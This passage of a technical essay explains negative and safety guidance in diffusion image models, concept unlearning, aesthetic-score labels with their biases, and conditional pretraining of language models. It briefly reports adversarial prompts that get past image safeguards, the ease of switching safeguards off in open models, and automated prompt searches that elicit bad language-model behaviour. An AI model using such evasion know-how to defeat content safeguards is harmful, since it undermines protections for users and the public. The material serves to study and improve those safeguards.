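| Value Sign Flip, tuned for avoidance | 0.545 | 0.870 | 0.952 |

Even the strongest setting failed nearly half the time, and it followed the main prompt less well. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.705 for avoidance on the same prompts, but took 47 seconds per picture instead of 3.

Ko and colleagues got a very different result for Value Sign Flip. On their test, it kept the unwanted object out of only 26.62% of FLUX-schnell pictures, barely more than the 24.50% with no negative prompt, while NASA reached 66.38% and their own method 85.25%. The two groups' tests differ in difficulty, since leaving out a bathtub is easier than drawing a bicycle without wheels, and each group had more reason to tune its own method than its rivals'. NASA's original code was not public, so both groups had to rebuild it or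 use a rebuilt version. The ranking of the attention methods is therefore unsettled. The evidence that ordinary negative prompts fail on fast models is much clearer. On FLUX-schnell, they kept the object out of 31.38% of pictures and cut image quality from 4.48 to 2.46.

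## Can negative guidance keep unwanted content out?

Users write negative prompts to get pictures they like, and they can try again if an unwanted bathtub appears. A developer can apply the same subtraction to every picture to keep out nudity or violence, but this is harder because the safeguard has to work nearly every time, even when the user wants the content, and leave harmless pictures alone.

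*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) presented an early safeguard of this kind for Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose developers had not removed inappropriate images from its training data. The researchers also collected 4,703 prompts from real users that tended to produce inappropriate pictures. Only 1.5% of these prompts contained toxic language, yet classifiers flagged 39% of the resulting pictures, so blocking offensive words would have stopped very few of them.

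### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

At each step the network makes three noise predictions: one without any text, one for the user's prompt c, and one for a safety text s, which lists unwanted things such as "hate", "nudity" and "weapons". The sampler combines them as follows:

ε̂_safe = ε̂(x_t) + γ · [ε̂(x_t, c) − ε̂(x_t) − μ · (ε̂(x_t, s) − ε̂(x_t))]

The sampler sets the weight μ separately for each number in the compressed picture. It takes the prediction for the prompt minus the prediction for the safety text. If the result is above a small threshold, μ is 0. Otherwise μ is the size of the difference times a strength setting between 200 and 5,000, up to a maximum of 1. (The formula as printed makes 1 the minimum, but the paper's explanation treats it as the maximum.)

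In the earlier example, the prediction is 0.3 without text and 0.5 with the prompt, and ordinary guidance at γ = 7.5 produces 1.8. If the prediction with the safety text is 0.6, the difference is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, μ is 1, and the guided prediction becomes 0.3 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.45. If the prediction with the safety text is 0.4, the difference is 0.1, which is above the threshold, so the guided prediction stays at 1.8. Using the same text as an ordinary negative prompt would have changed it to 1.15.

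Except in the strongest setting, the subtraction starts after a warm-up of 7 to 15 steps, so that the composition can form first. Ban and colleagues later found a similar benefit in delaying ordinary negative prompts. In all but the weakest setting, the sampler also keeps a running average of its corrections, including those it held back during the warm-up, and adds part of that average to later corrections. Content that takes up much of the picture therefore gets a stronger correction.

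| Setting | Pictures flagged as inappropriate | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.3 |
| Strongest | 9% | 18.8 |

An ordinary negative prompt reached 18%. The classifiers wrongly flag roughly 9% of pictures, so the strongest setting may have removed nearly all the unwanted content, but this test can't confirm that. FID worsened steadily, although people rated the safeguarded pictures as equal or better in quality about 63% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it is better evidence that quality was maintained than that people preferred the safer pictures.

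### Too weak and too strong at once

Later tests were less favourable. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) tested Safe Latent Diffusion on prompts written to get past safeguards. On the hardest set, a detector found nudity in 88% of the pictures, compared with 96% without any safeguard. The safeguard also made pictures from ordinary prompts worse, raising FID from 25.0 to 36.5.

This is hard to avoid with a fixed strength, because a setting high enough to stop a picture that is clearly developing into nudity also distorts a beach photograph, while lowering it enough to prevent the distortion lets the nudity through. *Decoupled Safety Control* attributes the problem to using the same unsafe text to define what to avoid, detect it, supply the correction and determine how long the correction lasts. When the paper's method chose the correction at each step based on the state of the picture, the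 88% fell to 17% and FID improved to 32.7.

The text describing the unwanted content can also be too broad. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) point out that blood and weapons look different, so a single direction for "violence" fits neither well. Their method finds the affected region and steers it from a specific unwanted thing, such as "naked body", toward a safe counterpart, such as "clothed person".

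They also warn that the usual yes-or-no detectors often count a ruined picture as safe, so a low rate of unsafe pictures means little unless the pictures are still usable. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) found that in fast generators, too, stronger guidance removed more unsafe content but reduced fidelity. It barely changed the pictures for safe prompts.

### Correcting only as much as needed

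In theory, as Koulischer and colleagues showed, the weight should grow with the probability that the unwanted content is present. *Concept Removal Guidance* finds that this works less well with free text than with fixed classes. The estimated probability rarely gets close to 1, so the weight stays near zero unless someone inflates it, and inflating it damages ordinary pictures. The paper replaces the probability with a score for how far the unwanted concept c₋ is present:

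presence = ‖ε̂(x_t, c) − ε̂(x_t)‖² − ‖ε̂(x_t, c) − ε̂(x_t, c₋)‖²

The score is high when the prediction for the user's prompt is far from the prediction without text and close to the one for the unwanted concept. At each denoising step, the sampler does the following:

1. It computes the score and combines it with the scores from earlier steps. The current score gets extra weight as a forecast of the finished picture.
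2. If the total is below a threshold, it leaves the prompt's prediction unchanged.
3. If the total is above the threshold, it works out the smallest change that would bring it down to the threshold.
4. It multiplies that change by 1.8, which made removal more reliable in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and applies it.

Suppose the model predicts 0.3 without text, 0.5 for the prompt and 0.6 for the unwanted concept. The score for this step is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. If the threshold is zero and there are no earlier steps, the smallest sufficient change moves the prompt's prediction from 0.5 to 0.45, which is equally far from 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying this change by the factor of 1.8 moves the prediction to 0.41 instead. If the prediction for the unwanted concept is 0.2, the score is negative and the prompt's prediction stays at 0.5.

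The main test used six sets of prompts written to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity despite a safeguard. The last column measures how much a safeguard changes the model's pictures for 1,000 ordinary prompts, so one that left them all unchanged would score zero.

| Method | Unsafe pictures, range over six sets | FID from the unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 66–95% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 51–89% | 62.6 |
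| Negative prompt with a fixed weight | 17–45% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 14–23% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1–16% | 36.1 |

An FID of 36.1 still indicates a substantial change to ordinary pictures, though it doesn't show whether they got worse. Their match to the prompt fell only slightly, from a CLIP score of 31.10 to 30.85. Lowering the threshold from 45 to 0 cut unsafe pictures on the hardest set from 21% to 8% but raised FID from 31 to 52, so the trade-off remains. The third prediction at each step increased the time per picture from 3.2 to 4.8 seconds.

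The safety figures somewhat overstate how well Concept Removal Guidance works, because the researchers chose the words of their negative prompt using pictures from two of the test sets. When a chatbot chose the words, the rate of unsafe pictures on the hardest set rose from 16% to 27%, above the 23% for dynamic negative guidance. On the other two sets in that comparison, Concept Removal Guidance stayed clearly ahead, at about 5%. On the newer Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, it again let through fewer unsafe pictures than a fixed negative prompt, but the two methods affected ordinary pictures almost equally (FID was 44.8 for both on Stable Diffusion XL, and 35.5 against 35.8 on Stable Diffusion 3). Its advantage in sparing harmless pictures may therefore be specific to the older model.

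Results also depend on the content. A classifier still flagged 25–30% of pictures as violent, down from 96–99%. Removing Van Gogh's style worked better. When thirty people tried to identify the artist from five options, the share of Van Gogh pictures they recognised fell from 84% to 26%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. They recognised the other four artists about as often as before.

### When the words stop working

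A developer can also train a finished model to forget a concept, which researchers call *unlearning*. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, did this by training negative guidance into the weights. Their network learns to answer the name of the unwanted concept with the prediction

ε̂_new(x_t, c₋) = ε̂_old(x_t) − η · (ε̂_old(x_t, c₋) − ε̂_old(x_t))

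where η sets the strength. Unlearning and guidance act at different stages, so it seems natural to use both. But the formula suggests a conflict. If the old predictions were 0.3 without text and 0.6 for "nudity", then at η = 1 the new prediction for "nudity" is 0.0. A negative prompt that subtracts the direction from 0.3 to 0.0 now pushes the picture toward 0.6, which is where nudity used to be.

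In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested the combination on models unlearned with another method, which trains on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. They made four versions with different degrees of forgetting and added Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting. The table shows the share of prompts that produced safe pictures. "Vector" is their repair, explained below.

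| Forgetting | Nudity: model alone | With words | With vector | Violence: model alone | With words | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 90% | 95% | 100% | 61% | 56% | 62% |
| More | 93% | 94% | 98% | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| Less | 72% | 72% | 99% | 61% | 76% | 88% |
| Least | 44% | 48% | 94% | 19% | 58% | 76% |

The violence results fit the explanation that training had cut the link between the words and the content. Guidance by words helped a lot after light unlearning and slightly hurt after the heaviest, so calling it "ineffective" is too strong. The nudity results look worse for guidance but are weaker evidence of a conflict, because *Concept Removal Guidance* tested the same medium setting on the same family of prompts and found no benefit even in the original model.

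SAFREE, which removes unsafe components from the numerical form of the prompt, gives a better test because it worked on the original model. Adding it to the four unlearned models lowered the share of safe results for nudity from 93% to 84% in one and from 72% to 68% in another, but raised it in the other two.

Shin and colleagues fix this by replacing the words in the negative prompt with a learned vector. They take pictures of the unwanted content, freeze the model's weights, and adjust a vector that stands in for a word until the model accurately predicts the noise added to those pictures. This works because the unlearned model can still represent the content, even though the usual words no longer lead to it. Finding the vector takes about 15 minutes per model, and a vector found for one version also worked on the other three.

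The repair requires a collection of harmful pictures, and the vector is itself sensitive because it represents the content that the training was supposed to remove. Using the vector also moved the pictures further from what the original model would have made. In the version with less forgetting, similarity on the nudity test fell from 0.74 with words to 0.63 with the vector, where 1 means identical.

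A developer can't predict how well two safeguards will work together from how well each works alone. If unlearning lets 28% of unsafe pictures through and guidance independently stops half of those, 14% remain. That calculation fails if unlearning removes what the model has learned about the unwanted content, because guidance relies on it. Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all such material from the training data for the same reason.

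Guidance still worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which had been trained on filtered images but with an unfiltered text encoder. For prompts that named a country followed by "body", filtering alone left nudity in 12% of pictures, guidance on the older unfiltered model left it in 9%, and both together left it in 6%. The filtered model evidently retained enough information about nudity for guidance to use. Safeguards against different content can also be combined. *Concept Removal Guidance* suppressed violence and nudity together almost as well as it suppressed each separately, but FID measured against the unguarded model's images rose to 43.

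### Switching it off

Anyone running an open model can switch off Safe Latent Diffusion or Concept Removal Guidance, like any other steering of the sampler, which also makes generation faster. A classifier that checks finished pictures doesn't depend on what the generator has learned about words, so it is a useful second safeguard on a hosted service, where the company controls the software. Users of an open model can remove the classifier just as easily, as Gandikota and colleagues note of the filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion. Even where users can't change the software, adversarial prompts sometimes defeat each of these measures.

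Gandikota and colleagues presented unlearning as a permanent alternative that would work even if users had the model's weights. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They distinguish avoidance, in which the model steers away from a concept when a prompt names it, from removal, in which the model can no longer produce it. In Lu and Kriplani's tests, Gandikota and colleagues' method looked more like avoidance.

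The two methods that came closest to removal did more damage to unrelated subjects. A classifier recognised those subjects in only 52–53% of their pictures, compared with 70–75% for the methods that mainly taught avoidance. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) likewise finds that aggressive unlearning often makes a model worse at combining objects and attributes for harmless prompts. A developer who releases the weights therefore faces much the same trade-off as with guidance, but cannot adjust the setting afterwards.

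## What happens when quality is a label the user can ask for?

Captions describe what a picture shows but rarely how good it is. Developers who want users to be able to ask for a good picture usually have to add quality labels to the training data themselves. Nobody can rate billions of pictures by hand, so developers collect ratings for a small sample, train a predictor on them and use it to score the rest.

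The earlier calculation with mislabelled pictures showed that guidance averages out random mistakes but magnifies consistent ones. A predictor tends to make consistent mistakes. If it overrates one picture for its glossy finish, it will probably overrate other glossy pictures too.

### How a predictor learns taste

The best-known predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit that collects image datasets from the web. Its founder, Schuhmann (2022), describes the predictor in *LAION-Aesthetics*. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the predictor computes a weighted sum of them, with weights fitted to people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann also tried more complicated networks. Some predicted the ratings slightly better, but he kept the weighted sum because he preferred how it ranked LAION's pictures.

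When LAION released its first set of highly rated pictures, it said the scores could be used for "custom filtering (or conditioning!)". Filtering keeps only the pictures above some score. Of LAION's 2.37 billion images with English captions, about a quarter score 5 or higher, 0.5% reach 6, and 0.03% reach 6.5. The first Stable Diffusion was trained on the pictures that scored at least 5. Conditioning instead gives the model each picture's score as a quality label.

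Either way, the result depends on whose ratings the predictor was trained on. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues traced those ratings in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). About 60% of the rated images were photographs from an English-language competition site, collected in 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings for those. The remaining 6% were logos, rated by 18 volunteers. Competition voters judged each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes, so their votes measured something different from the other ratings. Photographs that divided the voters tended to be unconventional, but the predictor was trained only on the averages, so it could not distinguish a divisive picture from a mediocre one.

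Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for "high quality". Sixty of those were Japanese woodblock prints, and none came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In a second art collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of street scenes, passed the threshold, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso. None of 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. In LAION's own data, captions that mention women were more common above the threshold than expected by chance, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The many photographs in the training data may explain why realistic images score higher.

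### Labels in Stable Diffusion XL

A filter imposes this taste on every user, whereas a label lets the user decide. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) used labels for two technical faults, the first of which was low resolution. Discarding every picture smaller than 256 pixels on either side would have removed 39% of their data, while enlarging the small pictures would have taught the model to make blurry ones. They enlarged the pictures but also gave the model each one's original height and width, so a user can ask for the look of a picture that was originally large.

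They tested this with three models trained on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels:

| Training data | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Only pictures that were large enough (70,000) | 43.8 | 111 |
| All pictures, no size label | 39.8 | 212 |
| All pictures, with size label | 36.5 | 215 |

The filtered model did worst, which Podell and colleagues attribute to too few training pictures. The first comparison therefore mostly reflects the amount of data. The label itself accounts for the smaller improvement, from 39.8 to 36.5.

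The second fault was bad cropping. Training software crops pictures to a standard shape at random positions, so earlier versions of Stable Diffusion learned to draw cats with the tops of their heads missing. SDXL receives the position of each crop as an input, and users normally ask for a crop of zero pixels from the top and left.

Size and crop are ideal labels because a computer can measure them exactly. The aesthetic score is only a prediction. It appears in SDXL's *refiner*, an optional second model that Podell and colleagues trained on high-quality pictures to improve the last 20% of the denoising. The standard software documentation, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL*, gives a default score of 6.0 for the main prediction and 2.5 for the reference prediction. (It refers readers to a section of the SDXL paper for an explanation, but that section covers only sizes and crops.) The guided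 prediction is then

ε̂_guided = ε̂(x_t, c₋, 2.5) + γ · (ε̂(x_t, c₊, 6.0) − ε̂(x_t, c₋, 2.5))

This works like a negative prompt, with a low score in place of words such as "ugly". If a user sets both scores to 6.0, the model still receives a request for quality, but guidance no longer exaggerates it. The refiner takes over only when little noise remains, so the score can change textures and faces much more easily than composition. When Podell and colleagues asked users to choose among four models, 48% chose SDXL with the refiner and 37% chose SDXL without it. That test covered the refiner as a whole, so it didn't measure how much the score contributed.

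### The Pony Diffusion tags

With Pony Diffusion V6, a quality label became part of nearly every prompt. The model is a version of SDXL that a developer who uses the name AstraliteHeart trained further on anime, cartoons and animal characters. Users learned to begin their prompts with six quality tags, from "score_9" and "score_8_up" down to "score_4_up".

Accounts differ on where the scores came from. The official page, PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6*, describes about 2.6 million training images ranked by the author's personal preferences, which sounds as if one person had rated them all. AstraliteHeart's own explanation, *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*, settles the matter:

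1. AstraliteHeart picked about 20,000 pictures in a range of styles, using the scores on image-sharing sites to get a mixture of good and bad.
2. They rated each of these by hand from 1 to 5.
3. They trained a model to predict the ratings from CLIP's representation of each picture.
4. That model scored all the other pictures. The scores helped decide which pictures to train on and which tag to put in each caption.

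The hand ratings thus cover less than 1% of the pictures in the training set. AstraliteHeart had used the image-sharing sites' own scores for early versions of the model, but found that they partly measured content. Explicit pictures and popular characters scored higher regardless of quality. Scores also differed between sites, so a score of 100 could put a picture in the top 1% on one site and be average on another.

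The long string was a mistake. In the previous version, the best pictures had the tag "score_9" and the next best had "score_8". For V6, AstraliteHeart wanted users to be able to ask for everything above a given level, and changed the captions:

| Rank of picture | Tags in the previous version | Tags in V6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | score_9 | score_9, score_8_up and so on down to score_4_up |
| Next best | score_8 | score_8, score_7_up and so on down to score_4_up |

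The model learned to associate good pictures with the whole string instead of with its parts. AstraliteHeart compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. "score_9" and "score_8_up" always occurred together in these captions, so the model could not learn what either meant alone. Pictures ranked 8 also lacked the tag "score_8_up", so even a model that learned every tag perfectly would have learned it as "ranked 9".

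Training was more than half finished when AstraliteHeart noticed the problem. They tried shorter tags for the rest of it, but this helped less than they had hoped. "score_9" still works alone, but PurpleSmartAI describes its effect as much weaker than the full string's. A quality label evidently works best in the exact form used in training, even when a person would expect a shorter form to mean the same thing.

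Users had a different complaint, that the tags also changed the style. A user guide, *Pony Diffusion V6 XL Prompting Resources and Info*, passes on the observation that the model leans toward Western art, particularly with the score tags, though less noticeably with the lower ones. It suggests adding "source_anime" to the prompt and putting tags such as "source_cartoon" and "source_furry" in the negative prompt. The observation comes from users' experience rather than measurement, but AstraliteHeart agrees that the tags have some bias and suggests trying without them when using an add-on that supplies its own style.

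A small bias in the quality tags can shift the style of the pictures a model produces. Suppose half the training pictures are Western cartoons and half are anime, and that 20% of the cartoons get the top tag but only 10% of the anime. By Bayes' rule, a faithful model then draws a cartoon 67% of the time when someone asks for the top tag without naming a style. In the tilted distribution at γ = 3, the share rises to 89%. The bias might be unintentional, because the person who rated the pictures slightly preferred one kind of drawing or the predictor detected quality more easily in it.

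The tags also help little in negative prompts. They go down only to 4, because also training on worse pictures would have cost much more. AstraliteHeart warns that "score_4" in a negative prompt therefore won't push the model away from really bad pictures. Filtering had removed the pictures from which the model could have learned a good reference prediction.

A quality tag also cannot remove a fault that good and bad pictures share. V6 sometimes produces the blocky marks of JPEG compression. In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, AstraliteHeart attributes them to some of the source pictures and to the training software, which saved images twice with slight compression. If the pictures tagged "score_9" went through the same process as the rest, asking for that tag could not remove the marks. In the same article, AstraliteHeart promises a version in which "score_9" works alone, with ratings based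 on comparisons between pictures.

### Asking for a number

Tags divide quality into a few levels, but *IQA-Adapter* (Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues, 2025) lets users ask for any level on a continuous scale. It uses 21 existing quality predictors, some of which measure technical faults such as blur and compression while others measure beauty. A small added network, the adapter, turns the requested scores into two extra tokens and feeds them to SDXL through separate attention layers, leaving the original weights fixed. The adapter learned from about three million captioned pictures with their scores, and then from 170,000 pictures that LAION's predictor had rated above 6.5.

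Requesting a score at the 99th percentile of the training data raised quality scores by an average of 7–9% for most adapters. Scores rose on many predictors, including those the adapter had not learned from. In a study where 1,017 participants compared images for 300 prompts, the high-quality setting beat plain SDXL on 60% of prompts and lost on 32%. Requesting the 1st percentile produced images with compression damage, so the model had also learned what low quality looks like.

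Abud and colleagues compared this with a more direct method that follows the gradient of a quality score at every denoising step, much as classifier guidance follows the gradient of a classifier. This method raised the score it followed, but generally not the others. In an earlier version of the paper, *IQA-Adapter* (2024), high strength produced grid-like patterns across the image with two of the predictors. With another, it produced small new objects that inflated the predictor's score.

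These adversarial patterns came from the gradient method, not the adapter. The gradient method favours anything that raises the score, including patterns that no real picture contains, while the adapter learns what highly rated pictures in the training data look like. This gives the adapter some protection against the predictor's mistakes about unrealistic patterns, but not against its mistakes about ordinary pictures. For example, adapters trained with LAION's predictor made colours more saturated. Requests for low beauty sometimes produced watermarks, probably because many of the low-scoring training pictures were watermarked stock photographs.

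The protection also weakens at stronger settings. The adapter has a strength setting, λ, which was 0.5 in most experiments. Quality stopped improving at about 0.75, and above 0.9 the pictures began to show faults. Abud and colleagues could also add guidance by giving the reference prediction a low score. At λ = 1 with strong guidance of this kind, the adapter sometimes produced "over-stylized" pictures that most of the predictors rated highly although they were not really better. The predictors had learned from different datasets, so their agreement suggests that they share some mistakes, which checking one predictor against another will not reveal.

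One of the failures shows that filtering the training data can undermine a label. The adapter trained only on LAION's aesthetic scores hardly responded to the score users requested, even when the same predictor measured the results. *IQA-Adapter* suggests that the last stage of training may be responsible. Every picture in that stage scored above 6.5, so the quality the adapter was supposed to control hardly varied.

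### Attractive faces

The clearest evidence of a consistent mistake concerns faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether people confuse an attractive face with a good picture. They had 47 participants rank sets of four faces described as AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. The instructions were to rank by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated how attractive they found each face.

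The test compared only the two real photographs in each set, which should be about equally realistic. Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher, whether they were asked about quality (p = 0.0018) or preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger for preference (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

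Mannering and colleagues then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard, on which models gain or lose points by winning or losing comparisons. They matched unattractive real faces against attractive AI-generated ones, with average attractiveness ratings of 34 and 68 out of 100. The AI-generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning roughly two comparisons in three. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, the real faces led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller (64 against 54), so the two leads are not directly comparable. The simulation shows that a leaderboard could reward a model for drawing more attractive people, but it does not measure how much this distorts any existing leaderboard.

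Reward models learn from human comparisons of this kind. To see whether they had picked up the same preference, Mannering and colleagues took 100 pictures of faces and used an image editor to change one attribute at a time, such as hair colour or face shape. With 40 attributes and four strengths of each edit, this gave 16,000 pictures. The table shows how strongly each model's score rose with edits that made a face more attractive:

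| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

LAION's aesthetic predictor served as a comparison because it did not learn from choices between generated pictures. It showed no clear preference for attractive faces, and its strongest correlation was with blond hair, at 0.37. ImageReward's bias may be weaker because the instructions to the people who ranked its pictures put less emphasis on personal taste.

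Edited pictures can mislead, because an edit may change more than the intended attribute. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026), LAION's predictor appeared to strongly favour darker skin on AI-generated faces. On 210 real photographs with the same skin-tone adjustments, the preference disappeared, and the predictor mainly penalised any departure from the original photograph. Mannering and colleagues also checked real, unedited photographs, using HPSv3 because it was the only one of the five predictors trained partly on real pictures. Its scores still correlated with attractiveness, but less strongly, at 0.35. The bias is therefore probably real, though the edited faces may exaggerate it.

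Optimizing for a quality score can override what the user asks for. Mannering and colleagues gave three image generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate network then rated the faces for attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 is supposed to measure how well a picture fits its prompt as well as how good it looks, yet the score rose as the faces stopped fitting the prompt. In a smaller test of 300 pictures with PixArt-α, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male.

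Developers can correct a bias they know about. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each score according to the attractiveness of the face, changing the scores as little as possible otherwise. On faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction needs a second predictor to estimate attractiveness, and that predictor has biases of its own.

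### When the label overtakes the quality

The glossy pictures from the earlier example show how such a bias grows with guidance. In that collection, 5% of the pictures are good and get the "good" label with probability 0.9, while 1% are bad but glossy and get it with probability 0.99. (For the rest, the probability is 0.1.) The tilted distribution then contains:

| γ | Good pictures | Glossy bad pictures | Plainly bad pictures | Average probability of a "good" label |
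|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 63% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 77% | 21% | 2% | 0.90 |
| 7.5 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 0.93 |
| 17 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 30 | 22% | 78% | 0% | 0.97 |

At first, guidance removes the plainly bad pictures, as intended, and the share of good ones peaks at about 78%, near γ = 3.4. After that, almost all the remaining pictures are either good or glossy. Each extra unit of γ multiplies the ratio of glossy to good pictures by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. Glossy pictures start out one-fifth as common as good ones, so the two are equally common when 1.1^γ = 5, at γ ≈ 16.9. The last column rises throughout, so a developer who measured success with the same predictor that supplied the labels would see steady improvement and choose the highest scale.

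Few people use a scale of 17, so with these numbers the glossy pictures would rarely take over completely. But the crossing point depends heavily on how well the predictor recognises good work:

γ_cross = ln(share of good / share of glossy) / ln(p_glossy / p_good)

If only 70% of good pictures get the label, because some are unconventional, the crossing point falls to about 4.6, well within the range people use. The formula describes the tilted distribution, which real samplers only approximate, so the exact scale will differ in practice. To find the actual scale, a developer would have to show people pictures made at several scales and ask about faults the predictor misses. Asking only which picture they prefer could bring back the bias toward attractive faces.

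## Is it better to remove bad training data or to label it?

Filtering removes bad examples from the training data, while labelling keeps them but marks them as bad, so that a user can ask the model for good output. The two methods give the same output when the model has learned its data perfectly and γ = 1, as the earlier example of mislabelled pictures showed. The choice matters because real models learn imperfectly. A model trained on labelled data can learn useful things from the bad examples, such as facts that the good ones lack. But it uses part of its capacity on them, and what it learns from them stays in its weights.

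Image models provide little controlled evidence on this choice. In Podell and colleagues' ImageNet test, size labels worked better than filtering, but the filter left only 70,000 pictures. The best comparisons come from language models, which learn to predict the next token of a text and write by predicting one token after another. Developers first train them on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and then fine-tune them.

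### Good and bad markers

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran the comparison that later studies build on. They trained small models, with 124 million weights, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They wanted to suppress toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide, PEP8. For each task, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code in the training data. They then compared ordinary training with five ways of using the scores:

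| Method | What it does with the scores |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest to fill the token budget |
| Conditional training | Puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line and trains on everything |
| Unlikelihood training | Trains normally on good passages and lowers the probability of each token in bad ones |
| Reward-weighted regression | Weights each passage by exp(R/β), where R is its score |
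| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same, but with the amount by which R exceeds the model's own estimate of it |

For toxicity, R is minus the probability that a passage is toxic. With β = 0.5, a sentence whose probability of being toxic is 1 counts 0.14 times as much as one whose probability is 0. Conditional training gives both sentences full weight and distinguishes them with a marker. To generate text, the sampler starts with the "good" marker, which corresponds to γ = 1 in an image model.

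Conditional training cut the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Only this method offered one of the best trade-offs between clean output and general ability on all three tasks. It also matched or slightly beat ordinary training on tests of language understanding, though its text was somewhat less varied. The two regression methods reduced unwanted content only slightly and made the models worse. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but poorly on the other tasks.

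Filtering always came first or second at suppressing unwanted content, and it produced the cleanest code. Korbak and colleagues also measured general ability by comparing each model's predictions with those of GPT-3, a much larger model, or, for code, a related model. On this measure, filtering reduced ability more than any other method on the personal information and code tasks. Yet on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filtering was the only method to match ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts per problem, while conditional training fell behind. Korbak and colleagues warn that the comparison with GPT-3 favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, so the programming test is probably the better guide, and filtering was arguably the best method for code.

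The comparison between labels and filtering is also not quite equal. The labels applied to single sentences, but the filter kept or dropped whole documents based on their average score, so a vicious sentence in a polite article could get through. Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked substantially better on sentences than on documents, so some of the advantage of conditional training may come from its finer detail. The program that labelled the training text also scored the results. This is harmless for PEP8, where a checker applies written rules, but it could hide a toxicity classifier's mistakes, as with the image quality predictors.

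Korbak and colleagues tested whether labels could wait until fine-tuning by taking ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and adding labels only for the rest. On personal information, labelling from the start gave a score of 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for labelling the last half and 0.0023 for the last tenth. They also used another language model to search for prompts that would bring out bad behaviour. After ten rounds, the model labelled from the start did about as badly on personal information as a fine-tuned one did after a single round. The advantage of labelling from the start partly reflects the amount of labelled text, since that model had between two and ten times as much of it. No method made the models safe against the search, and the scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

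### Asking for better mathematics and code

Korbak and colleagues used labels to suppress unwanted text, while *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used them to make models more capable. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, had a language model rate each training document's style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then give it an overall score from 1 to 5. They turned this score into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put the label at the start of the document.

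The researchers trained a model with 7.5 billion weights from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. They labeled only the documents from one mathematics collection and one code collection, about a fifth of the training text. The average score on eight tests rose from 43.1 with ordinary training to 48.7 with labels. Scores rose from 35.8 to 50.2 on school mathematics problems and from 42.2 to 53.9 on harder competition problems, but the score on ARC-Challenge, one of the general tests, fell from 58.1 to 56.1.

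A further experiment shows where the gain comes from. Cui and colleagues took a partly trained model, continued its training on labelled text, and then asked for each label in turn. The table gives the results after training on the mixed collection and, for a separate model, after training on code alone:

| Label requested | Average of eight tests, mixed text | HumanEval, code only |
|---|---|---|
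| Ordinary training, no labels | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| None | 46.8 | 37.5 |
| Low | 46.6 | 38.5 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 | 44.8 |
| Medium | 52.2 | 42.0 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 | 43.2 |
| High | 51.7 | 36.0 |

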